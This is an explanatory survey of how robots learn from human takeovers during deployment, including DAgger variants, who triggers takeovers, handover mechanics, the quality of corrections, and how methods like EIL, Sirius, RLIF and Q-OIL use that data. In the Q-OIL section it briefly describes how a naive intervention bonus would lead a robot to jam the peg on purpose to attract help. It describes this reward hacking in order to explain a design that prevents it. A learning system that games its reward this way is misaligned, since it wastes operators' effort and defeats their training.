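# Robot learning from human takeovers during deployment, and the cost of actions that cannot be undone

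## How robots learn from demonstrations and from their own mistakes

Learning from takeovers is a way to improve a robot while it works. A person watches the robot do its job, takes control when it starts to fail, fixes the problem and hands control back. A recording of the person's actions then becomes training data for the robot's next version. The practice grew out of imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying people. It addresses an old weakness of imitation learning, which is that data showing only successful attempts can't teach a robot how to recover from mistakes. With a physical robot, the practice also has a drawback that a simulator avoids, because nobody can put a real scene back exactly as it was and try something else.

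Suppose a robot arm on a workbench holds a peg in its gripper and has to push it into a hole in a metal block. Most attempts succeed. In some, the peg goes in at a slight angle and jams. In others, the gripper clips the block and knocks the peg off the workbench, out of the arm's reach. Current research often uses similar tasks. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained arms to plug in chargers and Ethernet cables, where a millimetre or less can decide whether an attempt succeeds.

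### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

The *state* is everything about the arm, the peg and the block at one moment that affects what happens next, including how the peg sits in the gripper and how hard it presses on the metal. The robot cannot sense all of this directly, so it relies on an *observation*, usually camera images plus readings from its own joints. An *action* is a command for the next instant, such as a set of target joint angles. The *policy* is the learned function that turns observations into the next actions, and today it is nearly always a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt, from the first movement to success, failure or the end of the allotted time. Afterwards somebody has to *reset* the scene by putting the peg and the block back into a usable starting position, which will be similar to the previous one but never identical.

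In imitation learning, the examples come from people, often through *teleoperation*. A person uses controls connected directly to the robot to move it through the task while a computer records the images, the robot's readings and the movements (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). The simplest training method, *behavioural cloning*, gives the network a recorded observation o, compares its output with the person's action a, and adjusts the network to make that action more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs. Each pair counts as a separate example.

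Good recordings are expensive because each one occupies a robot and a person. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and that apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful. These problems are worse for peg insertion than for most tasks. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) had sixteen people thread nuts, mesh gears and insert pegs by remote control. They describe such work as slow and error-prone even for experienced operators.

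*Reinforcement learning* does not need examples of the right action. The robot tries the task, receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to high scores more likely. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a person marks each finished episode as a success (reward 1) or a failure (reward 0). Because this reward arrives only at the end, many methods also train a *value function*, a learned estimate of how well the task will go from a given state, or after a given action in that state. A robot that learns this way can become better than its teachers, whereas one that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. But it has to fail many times first, and each failure on a physical robot takes time and wears the hardware.

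Many current systems begin with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Developers take a network trained on web images and text and train it further on robot data. The first VLA was Google's RT-2, which *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates to July 2023. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), most of the recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and one of them, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of teleoperated robot data.

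A VLA for manipulation usually predicts an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. The model that Xu and colleagues build on predicts 50 actions, which cover one second of movement, and the robot might carry out the first 20 before it computes new ones from a fresh observation. It would then push the peg for 0.4 seconds based on an old image.

### How small errors compound

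Behavioural cloning treats the recorded moments as independent. That assumption fails as soon as the robot moves by itself, because each action affects what the robot observes next.

In every demonstration, the operator centres the peg above the hole and then lowers it. The trained policy copies this well but stops one millimetre too far left, where the image differs slightly from any in the data. The most similar recorded images are all followed by downward movement, so the arm lowers the peg, which catches the rim and tilts. No demonstration shows a tilted peg on a rim, but the network still has to output an action, quite possibly more downward movement, and the peg jams. Each further action is based on an image even less like the training images, and the data contains no examples of recovery because no demonstrator ever had to free a peg.

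Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations its demonstrator met, and an attempt lasts T steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But the first mistake may put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it can go wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake occurs with probability at most Tε and can lead to at most T mistakes in total, so the expected number can reach T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that some problems attain it. With 100 steps per attempt and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound but only doubles the smaller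 figure.

This is a worst case for mistakes that can be counted. A peg that is slightly off may well slide in anyway. But errors in continuous movement can also be worse than the count suggests, because a deviation may be multiplied at every step and so grow exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) addresses this case.

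More demonstrations of the same kind do little to improve a robot's performance. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart around a floating track in a video game by copying a human player. Extra laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, since the laps were all much alike and showed no recoveries. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles because its data contained no examples of getting free. A robot with a jammed peg is in much the same situation if its demonstrations never show how to free one.

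Newer policies still have this problem, but less severely. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that action chunks reduce compounding error. On 90 simulated tasks, a policy that predicted single actions from an observation several steps old did as well as one that executed whole chunks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from relying on older observations, and the paper attributes another part to an effect like averaging over several models. None of these effects adds examples of recovery to the training data, and VLAs in deployment still reach unfamiliar states through noise and accumulated control errors, as *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) notes.

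### DAgger, and why people stopped labelling every state

If the trouble is that the learner reaches states its teacher never visited, one can let the learner go there and then ask the teacher what to do. Ross and colleagues turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on expert demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
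3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

In the peg example, the policy would run the arm, tilt the peg against the rim and jam it. An expert would label each moment with the action the arm should have taken, such as lifting the peg a little, straightening it, moving it right or trying again. After a few rounds, the data covers the mistakes this policy makes. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the policy's at random steps during collection, with a probability that shrinks each round. This keeps early, clumsy policies from filling the dataset with useless states.

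In the kart game, after 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. In the Mario game, the policy learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long. DAgger also has a mathematical guarantee that mistakes grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square, provided the expert could have recovered from them easily. The kart game also made falling off easy to recover from, because it returned the kart straight to the middle of the track.

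On a real robot, step 3 is the problem. At 50 commands per second, a 20-second attempt at the peg contains 1,000 states to label, and a half-trained policy is moving a real arm throughout. Many of those states are ones a competent policy would never enter. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) object in *Learning from Interventions* that the expert therefore spends effort on labels that won't matter once the policy improves.

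People are also poor at giving such labels. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to a lack of feedback. A person normally steers by reacting to how the machine responds, which is impossible if it never carries out their commands. Carrying out the expert's commands only at random steps is hardly better, because control then switches back and forth between human and machine, the controls seem to lag, and the person starts to overcorrect.

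Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared two ways of teaching a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Ten participants each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more to train one policy. To train a second policy, they watched half-speed videos of the robot's own attempts and used a mouse to enter what it should have done. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with after-the-fact labels about 40%. When five of the participants later labelled episodes they had driven themselves, their labels matched their driving poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement.

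In the same paper's simulated grid worlds, with a flawless expert, DAgger clearly beat plain demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear model, but the advantage disappeared with a more flexible one. This is a more basic challenge to DAgger, because it may mean that a big enough network needs no corrections at all. I would not rely on this result for the peg, however, since the simulated robot slipped to a wrong square on 16% of its moves, so the ordinary demonstrations already included many recoveries.

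*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* similarly concludes from theory that if demonstrators add a fixed amount of random noise to their actions, the data shows enough recoveries to make repeated questions to an expert unnecessary. Such noise covers slips of a millimetre, but it would seldom wedge a peg firmly, and deployed robots often get stuck in states like that.

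The approach that became usual keeps DAgger's central idea of collecting data from the states the learner itself reaches, but has the expert take over the controls when they see fit, as Kelly and colleagues proposed. A *takeover* is a period during the task in which a person replaces the policy's actions with their own. A *correction* is the set of actions the person executes during a takeover, recorded as training data. An *autonomous rollout* is a stretch of behaviour that the policy produces alone.

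### The deployment loop

Takeovers fit into ordinary operation because the person who rescues the task also produces the training data. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) built a system called Sirius on this idea, and its cycle of takeovers and training is typical.

Training begins with a warm start, in which operators teleoperate the arm through a small number of successful peg insertions and behavioural cloning turns these into a first policy good enough to be worth running. The arm then works while an operator watches. When the peg starts to tilt against the rim, or looks about to, the operator takes the controls, backs the peg out, straightens it and lets the policy continue. A business might tolerate an unfinished policy because the job gets done either way.

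The system records throughout this process. For each moment, Sirius stores the observation, the action and a tag that marks the source as a demonstration, the robot or a takeover. Other teams keep less data. For example, *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a cloth-folding robot for which only the stretches under human control are added to the dataset, as in the original human-gated method.

The policy is then retrained on old and new data together, though the method varies. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which concerns robot hands, each round starts again from the same public VLA and runs for 30,000 update steps, with a set share of every training batch reserved for the newest corrections. Without that share, a few minutes of freeing jammed pegs could easily have too little influence on training compared with hours of smooth insertions. The new policy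 then replaces the old one on the robot, and the cycle repeats. In Sirius, the arm keeps working with the current policy while the next one trains.

Recent versions add reinforcement learning so that they can also learn from autonomous rollouts, including failures. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combined demonstrations, takeovers and autonomous rollouts, with each episode marked as a success or failure. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot finished more than twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often. It once made espresso for 13 hours straight. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) extends this approach to a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that share their experience across eight tasks. Their average success rate was 95%.

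The operator intervenes less as the policy improves. In the driving experiments of Kelly and colleagues, the last training round yielded fewer human labels than planned because the car got into trouble too rarely, though someone still had to watch it.

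## What a takeover is, who starts it and how good the correction is

Because the person's commands fully replace the policy's in a takeover, Kelly and colleagues can describe it with a switch g, which is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise:

executed action = g × (person's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action)

A person chooses a correction using everything they can perceive, but the policy must later choose the same action from its own observation. For example, an operator may straighten a peg after seeing from the side that it is tilted, even though the tilt may not be visible in the robot's camera image.

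A takeover also has to begin in the middle of a task, in a state the policy itself reached. Several other kinds of human help resemble a takeover but differ on at least one of these points.

| Kind of help | How the robot got into the state | Whose commands move the robot | What the record can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The policy led it there | The person's alone | Actions that the person tried from that state |
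| Fresh demonstration | The person led it there from a reset | The person's alone | A whole attempt, usually without the policy's mistakes |
| After-the-fact label | The policy led it there | The policy's | Actions that the person suggests but never tries |
| Shared control | Policy and person together | Both, combined | The person's adjustment to the policy's command |
| Emergency stop | The policy led it there | Nobody's | That something was wrong, but not what to do instead |
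| Reset | Usually the end of an attempt | None that belong to the task | Usually nothing |

Some common practices don't count as takeovers under this definition. Operators often watch a robot fail, arrange a similar starting scene and demonstrate the task again, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) call "observe-then-collect" in *Compliant Residual DAgger*. The new demonstration may never pass through the state that caused the failure. Straightening the peg by hand doesn't count either, because the robot makes no movement that its policy could copy.

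The interface that Xu, Hou and colleagues built is a harder case because the policy keeps running while a person pushes on a handle at the end of the arm. The arm yields like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 5 newtons shifts it by roughly 5 millimetres. The person can feel which way the policy is moving the arm. A button on the handle marks when the correction starts and ends, and the system records the policy's command, the person's adjustment and the contact force. The force matters because the person's hand was holding the arm in position and will be gone when the robot repeats the movement, so the position alone would be misleading.

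By the definition above, this is shared control, since the policy's commands still count. The paper's experiments compared gentle pushes with takeovers, starting from policies that flipped up books on a shelf 40% of the time and fitted a belt onto pulleys 20% of the time. The researchers collected 50 correction episodes with each method, then trained a small network to adjust the original policy's output. Success rose to 100% and 70% with data from gentle pushes, and to 55% and 40% with takeover data. Policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, noisy movements.

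This is weaker evidence against takeovers than it looks. The takeover condition used the same handle and set the arm's stiffness to zero at the switch, so the arm went limp in the person's hand. A system with a smoother switch might do better. A network that only adjusts another policy's output also suits small pushes particularly well, and each condition had only 20 trials. The spring that keeps corrections gentle also limits their size, so an operator who needs to pull out a jammed peg and grasp it again would still have to take over.

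### Who starts the takeover

In the simplest arrangement, the person decides when to take over. In the driving experiments of Kelly and colleagues, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel whenever the car seemed to be leaving the states they considered safe, and gave it back by pressing a button. This rule needs no extra model, but somebody has to watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues call the method unsuitable where a person can't recognise and react to danger quickly enough, so its typical failure is a late takeover. As one remedy, *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) proposes showing the operator the policy's planned motion so that they can step in before the error.

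People can also hand back control too late. Tang and Zhi (2026) compared manual and automatic switching in *AutoIntervene* on seven tasks for a pair of robot arms. After two rounds of training, the average success rate was 68.6% with manual switching and 80.0% with automatic switching, even though manual switching recorded more human control per task (about 180 seconds, compared with 123). They attribute part of the gap to operators who kept steering after the problem was solved, which filled the data with situations the policy could already handle.

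The alternative is for the robot to request the takeover. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, base this on two estimates:

- Novelty is the disagreement among several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. Where the data has good coverage, the copies should choose similar actions.
- Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the probability of success, with later successes counting for slightly less. It can be high in familiar states too, such as when a ring is wedged against the side of the peg it should slide over.

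The robot calls the person when either score exceeds its threshold. It takes back control when the person's action is close to the policy's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth. The operator states how often they are willing to be called, so nobody has to tune the thresholds by hand. For a rate of 1%, the robot sets both takeover thresholds at the 99th percentile of the scores it has seen so far.

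In simulation, a robot had to thread a ring over a peg. After training, it succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts with this rule, 57 with human-started takeovers and 24 with behavioural cloning. Removing either novelty or risk from the rule lowered the number of successes to 49. But the rule also produced about twice as many human actions per successful training episode as human-started takeovers did (44 against 20), so some of its advantage may come from more data rather than better timing.

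The argument for robot-started takeovers is more convincing when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots and play a memory card game between the robots' calls for help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session. When the same people watched the robots without playing the game and decided for themselves when to take over, the average was 5.1.

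Such rules can call for help when nothing is wrong or miss a real problem. Tang and Zhi measured both kinds of error for two older rules on a task in which the robot opens a box. In ten runs they moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the robot would miss the lid, and in another ten they left it in place. A rule based on the predicted disagreement between policy and person caught 40% of the failures but interrupted 8 of the 10 normal runs. A rule based on novelty caught 80% but interrupted 9 of the 10 normal runs. Their own rule, which compares both the camera images and the policy's proposed action chunk with recordings of successful attempts, made no errors in this test. Without the image comparison it missed every failure, because the policy kept proposing ordinary movements towards where the lid had been. They did not test ThriftyDAgger. Its risk score has the further limit of treating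 all failures alike, whereas some robots ask for help specifically before a mistake that nobody can repair.

A third arrangement hands the decision to a learned intervention agent. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train one alongside a policy that is learning by reinforcement. At each decision point, the agent picks whichever of these has the highest estimated value:

- the policy itself, for a limited time;
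- a trajectory correction, which steers the gripper back to a point on a recorded successful demonstration;
- a program for the particular task, which combines ready-made movements such as "open the gripper" with estimates of where the objects are.

The agent's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either helper and for long stretches of control. The agent can easily come to rely on a dependable helper and never detect that the policy has improved. To prevent this, the system regularly makes the policy run for a stretch without help and measures how far it gets along the demonstrated path. If the policy does well several times in a row, the system lengthens the next unassisted stretch.

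Across five tasks on a real arm, the trained robots succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives. People controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% in a standard system with human corrections. But people and automated helpers together controlled 56.04% of the steps, so the policy ran without assistance less than half the time. Most of these interventions aren't takeovers as defined here, because no person is involved. The work has partly moved from operating the robot to writing the helper program. Training depends heavily on that program, and success fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues removed it. The helpers can also fail, for example when the system misjudges where an object is, so a person remains on hand as a safety override.

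### The handover

However a takeover starts, it can go wrong in the first fraction of a second, because the position of the operator's controls probably doesn't match that of the robot's arm. If the arm simply moves to match the controls, it may jerk sideways while a peg is half inserted.

There are two common fixes. Tang and Zhi use a second pair of arms as the controls and send the policy's commands to both pairs, so the control arms already match the robot's when the operator takes hold. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses relative motion. The operator moves a small cube that a camera tracks. Pressing a key starts the takeover and stores the positions of the cube and the robot's wrist. The wrist then copies only the cube's movement since the key press.

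When a policy plans actions in chunks, some may still be queued when the operator takes over. If the policy has planned 20 actions and the operator takes over after the twelfth, eight remain. Unless the system clears them, they may conflict with the operator's commands or run after the operator lets go, when the peg has moved. Xu, Hou and colleagues therefore clear the queue at the start of a takeover. The policy also needs a new observation when control returns. *RESETTLE* (2026), whose corrections are automatic, discards the pending actions, carries out one recovery action and restarts the policy from a new observation.

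Takeovers are harder to handle when the robot is in contact with an object. If it is pressing a peg into a hole, the operator cannot instantly reproduce the force it was exerting. Xu, Hou and colleagues point out that the resulting jolt also enters the training data, where it looks intentional.

The problem is worst for robot hands with many joints. An operator wearing a sensor glove usually rests with an open hand while the policy works. If the robot is holding a drill when control switches directly to the operator, it copies the open hand and drops the drill. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "gesture jump". Its system, HandITL, controls two arms and two hands with 21 joints each. When a takeover begins, HandITL stores the shape of both the operator's hand and the robot's. At every step after that, it looks for robot joint angles that reproduce the change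 in the operator's fingertip positions since the takeover, so the robot keeps its grip if the operator's hand stays still. Extra terms in this search favour firm pinches, keep the fingers from colliding and discourage sudden movement.

HandITL also has a "copilot" mode, in which the policy keeps control and the operator adds small adjustments. In this mode, the operator's wrist velocity is added to the policy's arm command, and the adjustment fades when the wrist stops.

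The headline result is that the jump in the hand command at the moment of takeover was 99.8% smaller than with a direct switch. This was in a task with a bread clip, where the operator's open hand makes the mismatch especially large. With the drill, the reduction works out at about 99%. The other headline figure, 87.5% fewer grasp failures, is based on a small count. When two operators picked up and placed parts in ten trials, repeated grasps fell from eight to one and average time fell from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. These trials began with the operator already in control, so they measure how well people can work through the interface, not the handover. Operators did worse at pressing the drill's trigger, succeeding in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 with ordinary teleoperation. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of touch feedback and to the relative mapping, which differs slightly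 from what operators expect.

An hour of HandITL data also produced better policies than an hour of new teleoperated demonstrations, by 19% on average over three long tasks. Copilot data generally did better than data from full takeovers, which fits the result from the gentle-push experiments. Li and colleagues suggest the same reason, that small adjustments keep the robot close to situations the policy would reach alone.

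DexHiL also lets one person correct an arm and a hand together, with a plain switch between human and policy control. A neural network translates the glove's readings into joint angles. Han and colleagues train it on the four fingers first and then add the thumb, because a single network for all five fingers tended to turn every grasp into a pinch. The arm's motion is relative, but the fingers follow the glove directly, so the operator presumably still has to shape their hand roughly like the robot's before taking over.

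DexHiL is more distinctive in how it selects data. If an attempt contains several takeovers, the system keeps only the part from the start of the last takeover to the end of the task. Han and colleagues argue that the earlier parts contain mistakes and contradictory actions. They also raise the weight of corrections until they make up half of the training signal. After three rounds, the robot pulled a tissue from its packet in 19 of 20 trials and picked up a plush toy in 13 of 20. With the same number of ordinary demonstrations instead of corrections, it succeeded in 15 tissue trials and 7 toy trials. With corrections but no extra weight on them, it succeeded in 16 and 4, so in this experiment corrections were not clearly better than demonstrations until training gave them more weight.

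### How good the corrections are

All these methods assume to some extent that the person knows what to do. But people may give poor examples even when they control the robot throughout. In a takeover, they also have to start from an awkward state they didn't choose, often at short notice.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption directly. Eight people familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks while it learned by reinforcement. They watched two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a small joystick-like controller that also moves up and down. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. For comparison, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task, along with value functions.

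Participants stepped in after the value of the state, as estimated by the reference value function, had stopped rising or had begun to fall. By the same measure, the robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, whereas many earlier simulations of human supervisors assume that people step in when the robot's current action is bad. The protocol may have contributed to this result, since participants were supposed to intervene when the robot seemed unsuccessful or too slow. Recent progress is a fairly weak predictor of takeovers. On held-out test data, a rule based on it found 61% of the moments of human intervention, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real ones. A rule based on bad actions did worse, finding 45% of the moments of intervention, and only 11% of the moments it flagged were real.

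The corrections were often poor. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, a state's value depends on how many steps remain, so the researchers could convert values into distances from success. An action's score is the number of steps to the goal after taking it, divided by the number after the best action, so 1 is ideal. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for the same kind of action in ordinary demonstrations. Of all takeovers, 30.1% ended further from the goal than they began. The person's action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant.

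One reason may be that people and robots solve the task differently. A person may reach for the right side of an object when the robot has been learning to grasp the left. In the same states, the fully trained policies preferred different actions from the human ones, and the reference value function rated the policies' actions at least as highly. This difference also makes the reference value function a somewhat harsh measure of human corrections. It is a learned estimate, so it may undervalue a workable approach that the reference policy never adopted, or be unreliable in states that this policy seldom visited.

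Because the study was simulated, it leaves open how well people would correct a real robot. Participants worked from two rendered images and could not feel contact or rotate the gripper. An operator beside a real robot can lean over and look, which might improve corrections. Nothing in the simulation could break, however. With a real peg and a costly gripper, people might take over earlier and move more cautiously, or they might panic. The study also fixed the gripper's starting position and the goal for each task, so it provides little evidence about messy workplaces. Repeating it on hardware would be difficult because a reference policy and value function of similar quality would require a lot of physical practice. Teegavarapu and colleagues call for a larger and more varied group of participants in the real world.

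Poor corrections can still be useful. An operator who frees a jammed peg clumsily has shown the robot that the peg can come free, and the robot can look for a quicker way later. The paper's learning method, also called Q-OIL, uses corrections in this spirit, as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus b to the reward for every step under human control, and it trains two value functions with different targets:

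task value: reward + γ × (task value of the next step)

optimistic value: reward + b + γ × (task value of the next step)

Here γ is a discount slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The policy learns to choose actions with a high optimistic value, and a small extra term also trains it to imitate the corrections.

The second value function keeps the robot from learning to cause takeovers. Suppose b is 0.1, γ is 0.99 and a takeover lasts 20 steps. If a single value function included the bonus and built on its own estimates, the start of that takeover would be worth about 1.8 in bonuses alone, while finishing the task earns a reward of 1. That value would spread back to the steps before the takeover, and the robot would learn to jam the peg to get help. In Q-OIL, both targets build on the task value, which contains no bonus, so each human step earns the bonus once and the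 steps before the takeover earn none. As the robot improves and takeovers become rare, the bonus has less influence on training.

In a further study, four people supervised two simulated tasks under six learning methods, and Q-OIL did best. Imitating the corrections directly also helped, but performance levelled off lower than with Q-OIL. On a real arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL also improved a VLA that controls two arms. The robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, but never completed the task when trained with a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning. The supervisor controlled 18.1% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the other method.

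Other methods, such as ROVE, deal with poor corrections by estimating the value of individual actions. How much these methods help depends on how good the corrector is. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the person with a simulated corrector that always succeeded, direct imitation was competitive again, but Q-OIL performed better when the simulated corrector made mistakes.

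## What a takeover tells the learner

Copying the correction uses only part of what a robot records when a person steps in. Suppose one attempt at inserting the peg lasts 20 seconds, and the robot records ten commands a second. The policy carries the peg to the block, stops a millimetre too far left at 9 seconds and starts to lower it. At 10 seconds the peg catches the rim, and the policy keeps pushing. The operator takes over at 12 seconds, lifts the peg, straightens it, centres it above the hole and lets go at 16 seconds. The policy then lowers it in. Of the 200 recorded commands, 40 are the operator's. A learning method can use four signals in this recording, and each depends on an assumption about the operator.

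| Signal | Where it is in the episode | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective actions | 12 to 16 s | The person's actions suit the state | A clumsy operator wedges the peg harder before freeing it |
| Suspicion of the actions just before the takeover | About 10 to 12 s | The mistake came shortly before the takeover | A late supervisor steps in long after the mistake |
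| Approval of the stretches left alone | 0 to 10 s and 16 to 20 s | The person was watching and would have objected | A distracted supervisor misses a bad grasp |
| Timing of the takeover | 12 s | The person always steps in at about the same level of trouble | An overcautious supervisor interrupts a peg that would have slid in |

Even this fairly quick operator leaves a misleading record. The jam began with the stop at 9 seconds, but a method that marks only the last two seconds before a takeover as suspect counts that stop as approved.

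The corrective actions are also incomplete as training data, because they start after things have gone wrong. A robot that learned only from seconds 12 to 16 might learn to free jammed pegs without learning to avoid jamming them. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which a policy copies the corrections perfectly but is still arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers.

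Late takeovers make this worse. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a vehicle that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor acts just before the crash, the vehicle learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. In their simulations, policies trained on late takeovers did worse overall than policies trained on prompt ones, even though late takeovers might have made the policy more robust by covering more unusual situations.

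### Using the robot's own actions

If a system kept only the corrections, as Kelly and colleagues did, it would learn nothing from the 160 policy commands in the peg recording. But Spencer and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a supervisor often only wants the robot to do well enough not to need help. The stretches without a takeover are evidence of what counts as well enough.

Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), turns this evidence into constraints on a learned score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The score works like a value function with the sign reversed, so lower is better, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. The constraints use a threshold B, which was 0 in the experiments:

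- in a stretch left alone, Q(s, a) ≤ B;
- just before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B;
- during a takeover, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

Training penalises each violation by its size. The penalties are max(0, Q − B) for an approved action, max(0, B − Q) for a suspect one, and the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all alternatives for a correction. If the network gives the push at 11 seconds a score of −0.2, the penalty is 0.2 and training raises the score. If it gives the operator's lift at 13 seconds a score of 0.5 and another downward push 0.3, the penalty is again 0.2, and training moves the two scores towards the right order. Q only separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones and ranks the person's choice best; it does not add up future rewards as an ordinary value function does.

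EIL therefore keeps the robot's own actions without teaching the policy to repeat them. If the arm takes a slightly roundabout path to the block, that path stays acceptable, as does any other path that scores below the threshold.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a corner without hitting anything. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead. The car needed 311 human commands before it turned the corner reliably. A car that learned only from corrections needed only 223, but it weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier, probably because its data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. In simulation, by contrast, EIL needed the least human control of the methods compared.

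Their theory allows for even less feedback. The guarantee for the first two constraints holds without the third, so in principle a robot could learn from someone who only pressed an emergency stop.

Sirius, the deployment system of Liu and colleagues, stays closer to plain imitation. It infers how far the person trusted each recorded action and imitates trusted actions more strongly. It maximises the sum of w(c) × log π(a | o), where c is the class of the recorded moment and

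w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

P(c) is the share of the dataset that belongs to class c, and P*(c) is the share that class should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to 50% for takeovers and 0 for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

Suppose a dataset contains 20% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% steps just before takeovers and 65% other robot actions. Demonstrations then get a weight of 1, takeovers 5, the steps just before takeovers 0, and other robot actions about 0.46. The window treated as suspect before each takeover is 15 actions long, or about two seconds, which was roughly how long the operator took to react.

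Sirius imitates most of the robot's own actions at a reduced weight and leaves out the suspect ones. This is milder than what EIL does, since a weight of 0 does not train the policy to avoid pushing on a tilted peg. The fixed window is also a weakness, because if the operator had reacted at 15 seconds instead of 12, Sirius would have imitated the first three seconds of pushing as trusted behaviour.

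In simulation, the policy got worse when any one class lost its special weight, and also when the share of takeovers moved far from 50% in either direction. In another test, Liu and colleagues limited storage to 500 episodes, which was 15% of the data for one task and 30% for the other. When the system deleted the episodes with the fewest takeovers first, the policy did at least as well as with all the data and trained about twice as fast. This suggests many episodes without takeovers add little, at least when the robot already has plenty of similar ones. But each task had only one operator, so the best window and weights may differ for other people.

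*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses takeovers as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. The action just before a takeover receives a reward of −1, and every other action receives 0. The method needs no measure of task success and does not assume that the correction was any good. It trains a value function on every action by the robot and the person.

The value function spreads the penalty backwards without a fixed window. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the stop at 9 seconds, 29 steps before the penalised action, has a value of about −0.75 in this episode. Carrying the peg at 3 seconds has a value of about −0.41. But many successful episodes begin with the same carrying motion and earn 0. If one attempt in ten ends in a takeover, the average for carrying is about −0.04. Stopping too far left leads to a takeover nearly every time, so its average stays close to −0.75. With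 enough episodes, the value function can assign a low value to an early mistake that Sirius would have imitated.

This reward leaves out the task, so a robot that held the peg still would also earn 0 unless someone took over. Someone probably would, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls.

Luo and colleagues also compare the theoretical limits of RLIF and imitation. Let V* be the expected return of the best possible policy, V_exp that of the person's own way of acting, and V_ref that of the policy behind the person's judgement of when to step in. The gap between RLIF's policy and the best one is at most

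min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

δ is how much worse the robot's action has to be before the person steps in, ε is how often the learned policy disagrees with the person's choices or judgement, and γ is the discount factor. When the robot imitates corrections, V* − V_exp replaces the minimum. So RLIF could work with a person who handles the controls badly but recognises mistakes well.

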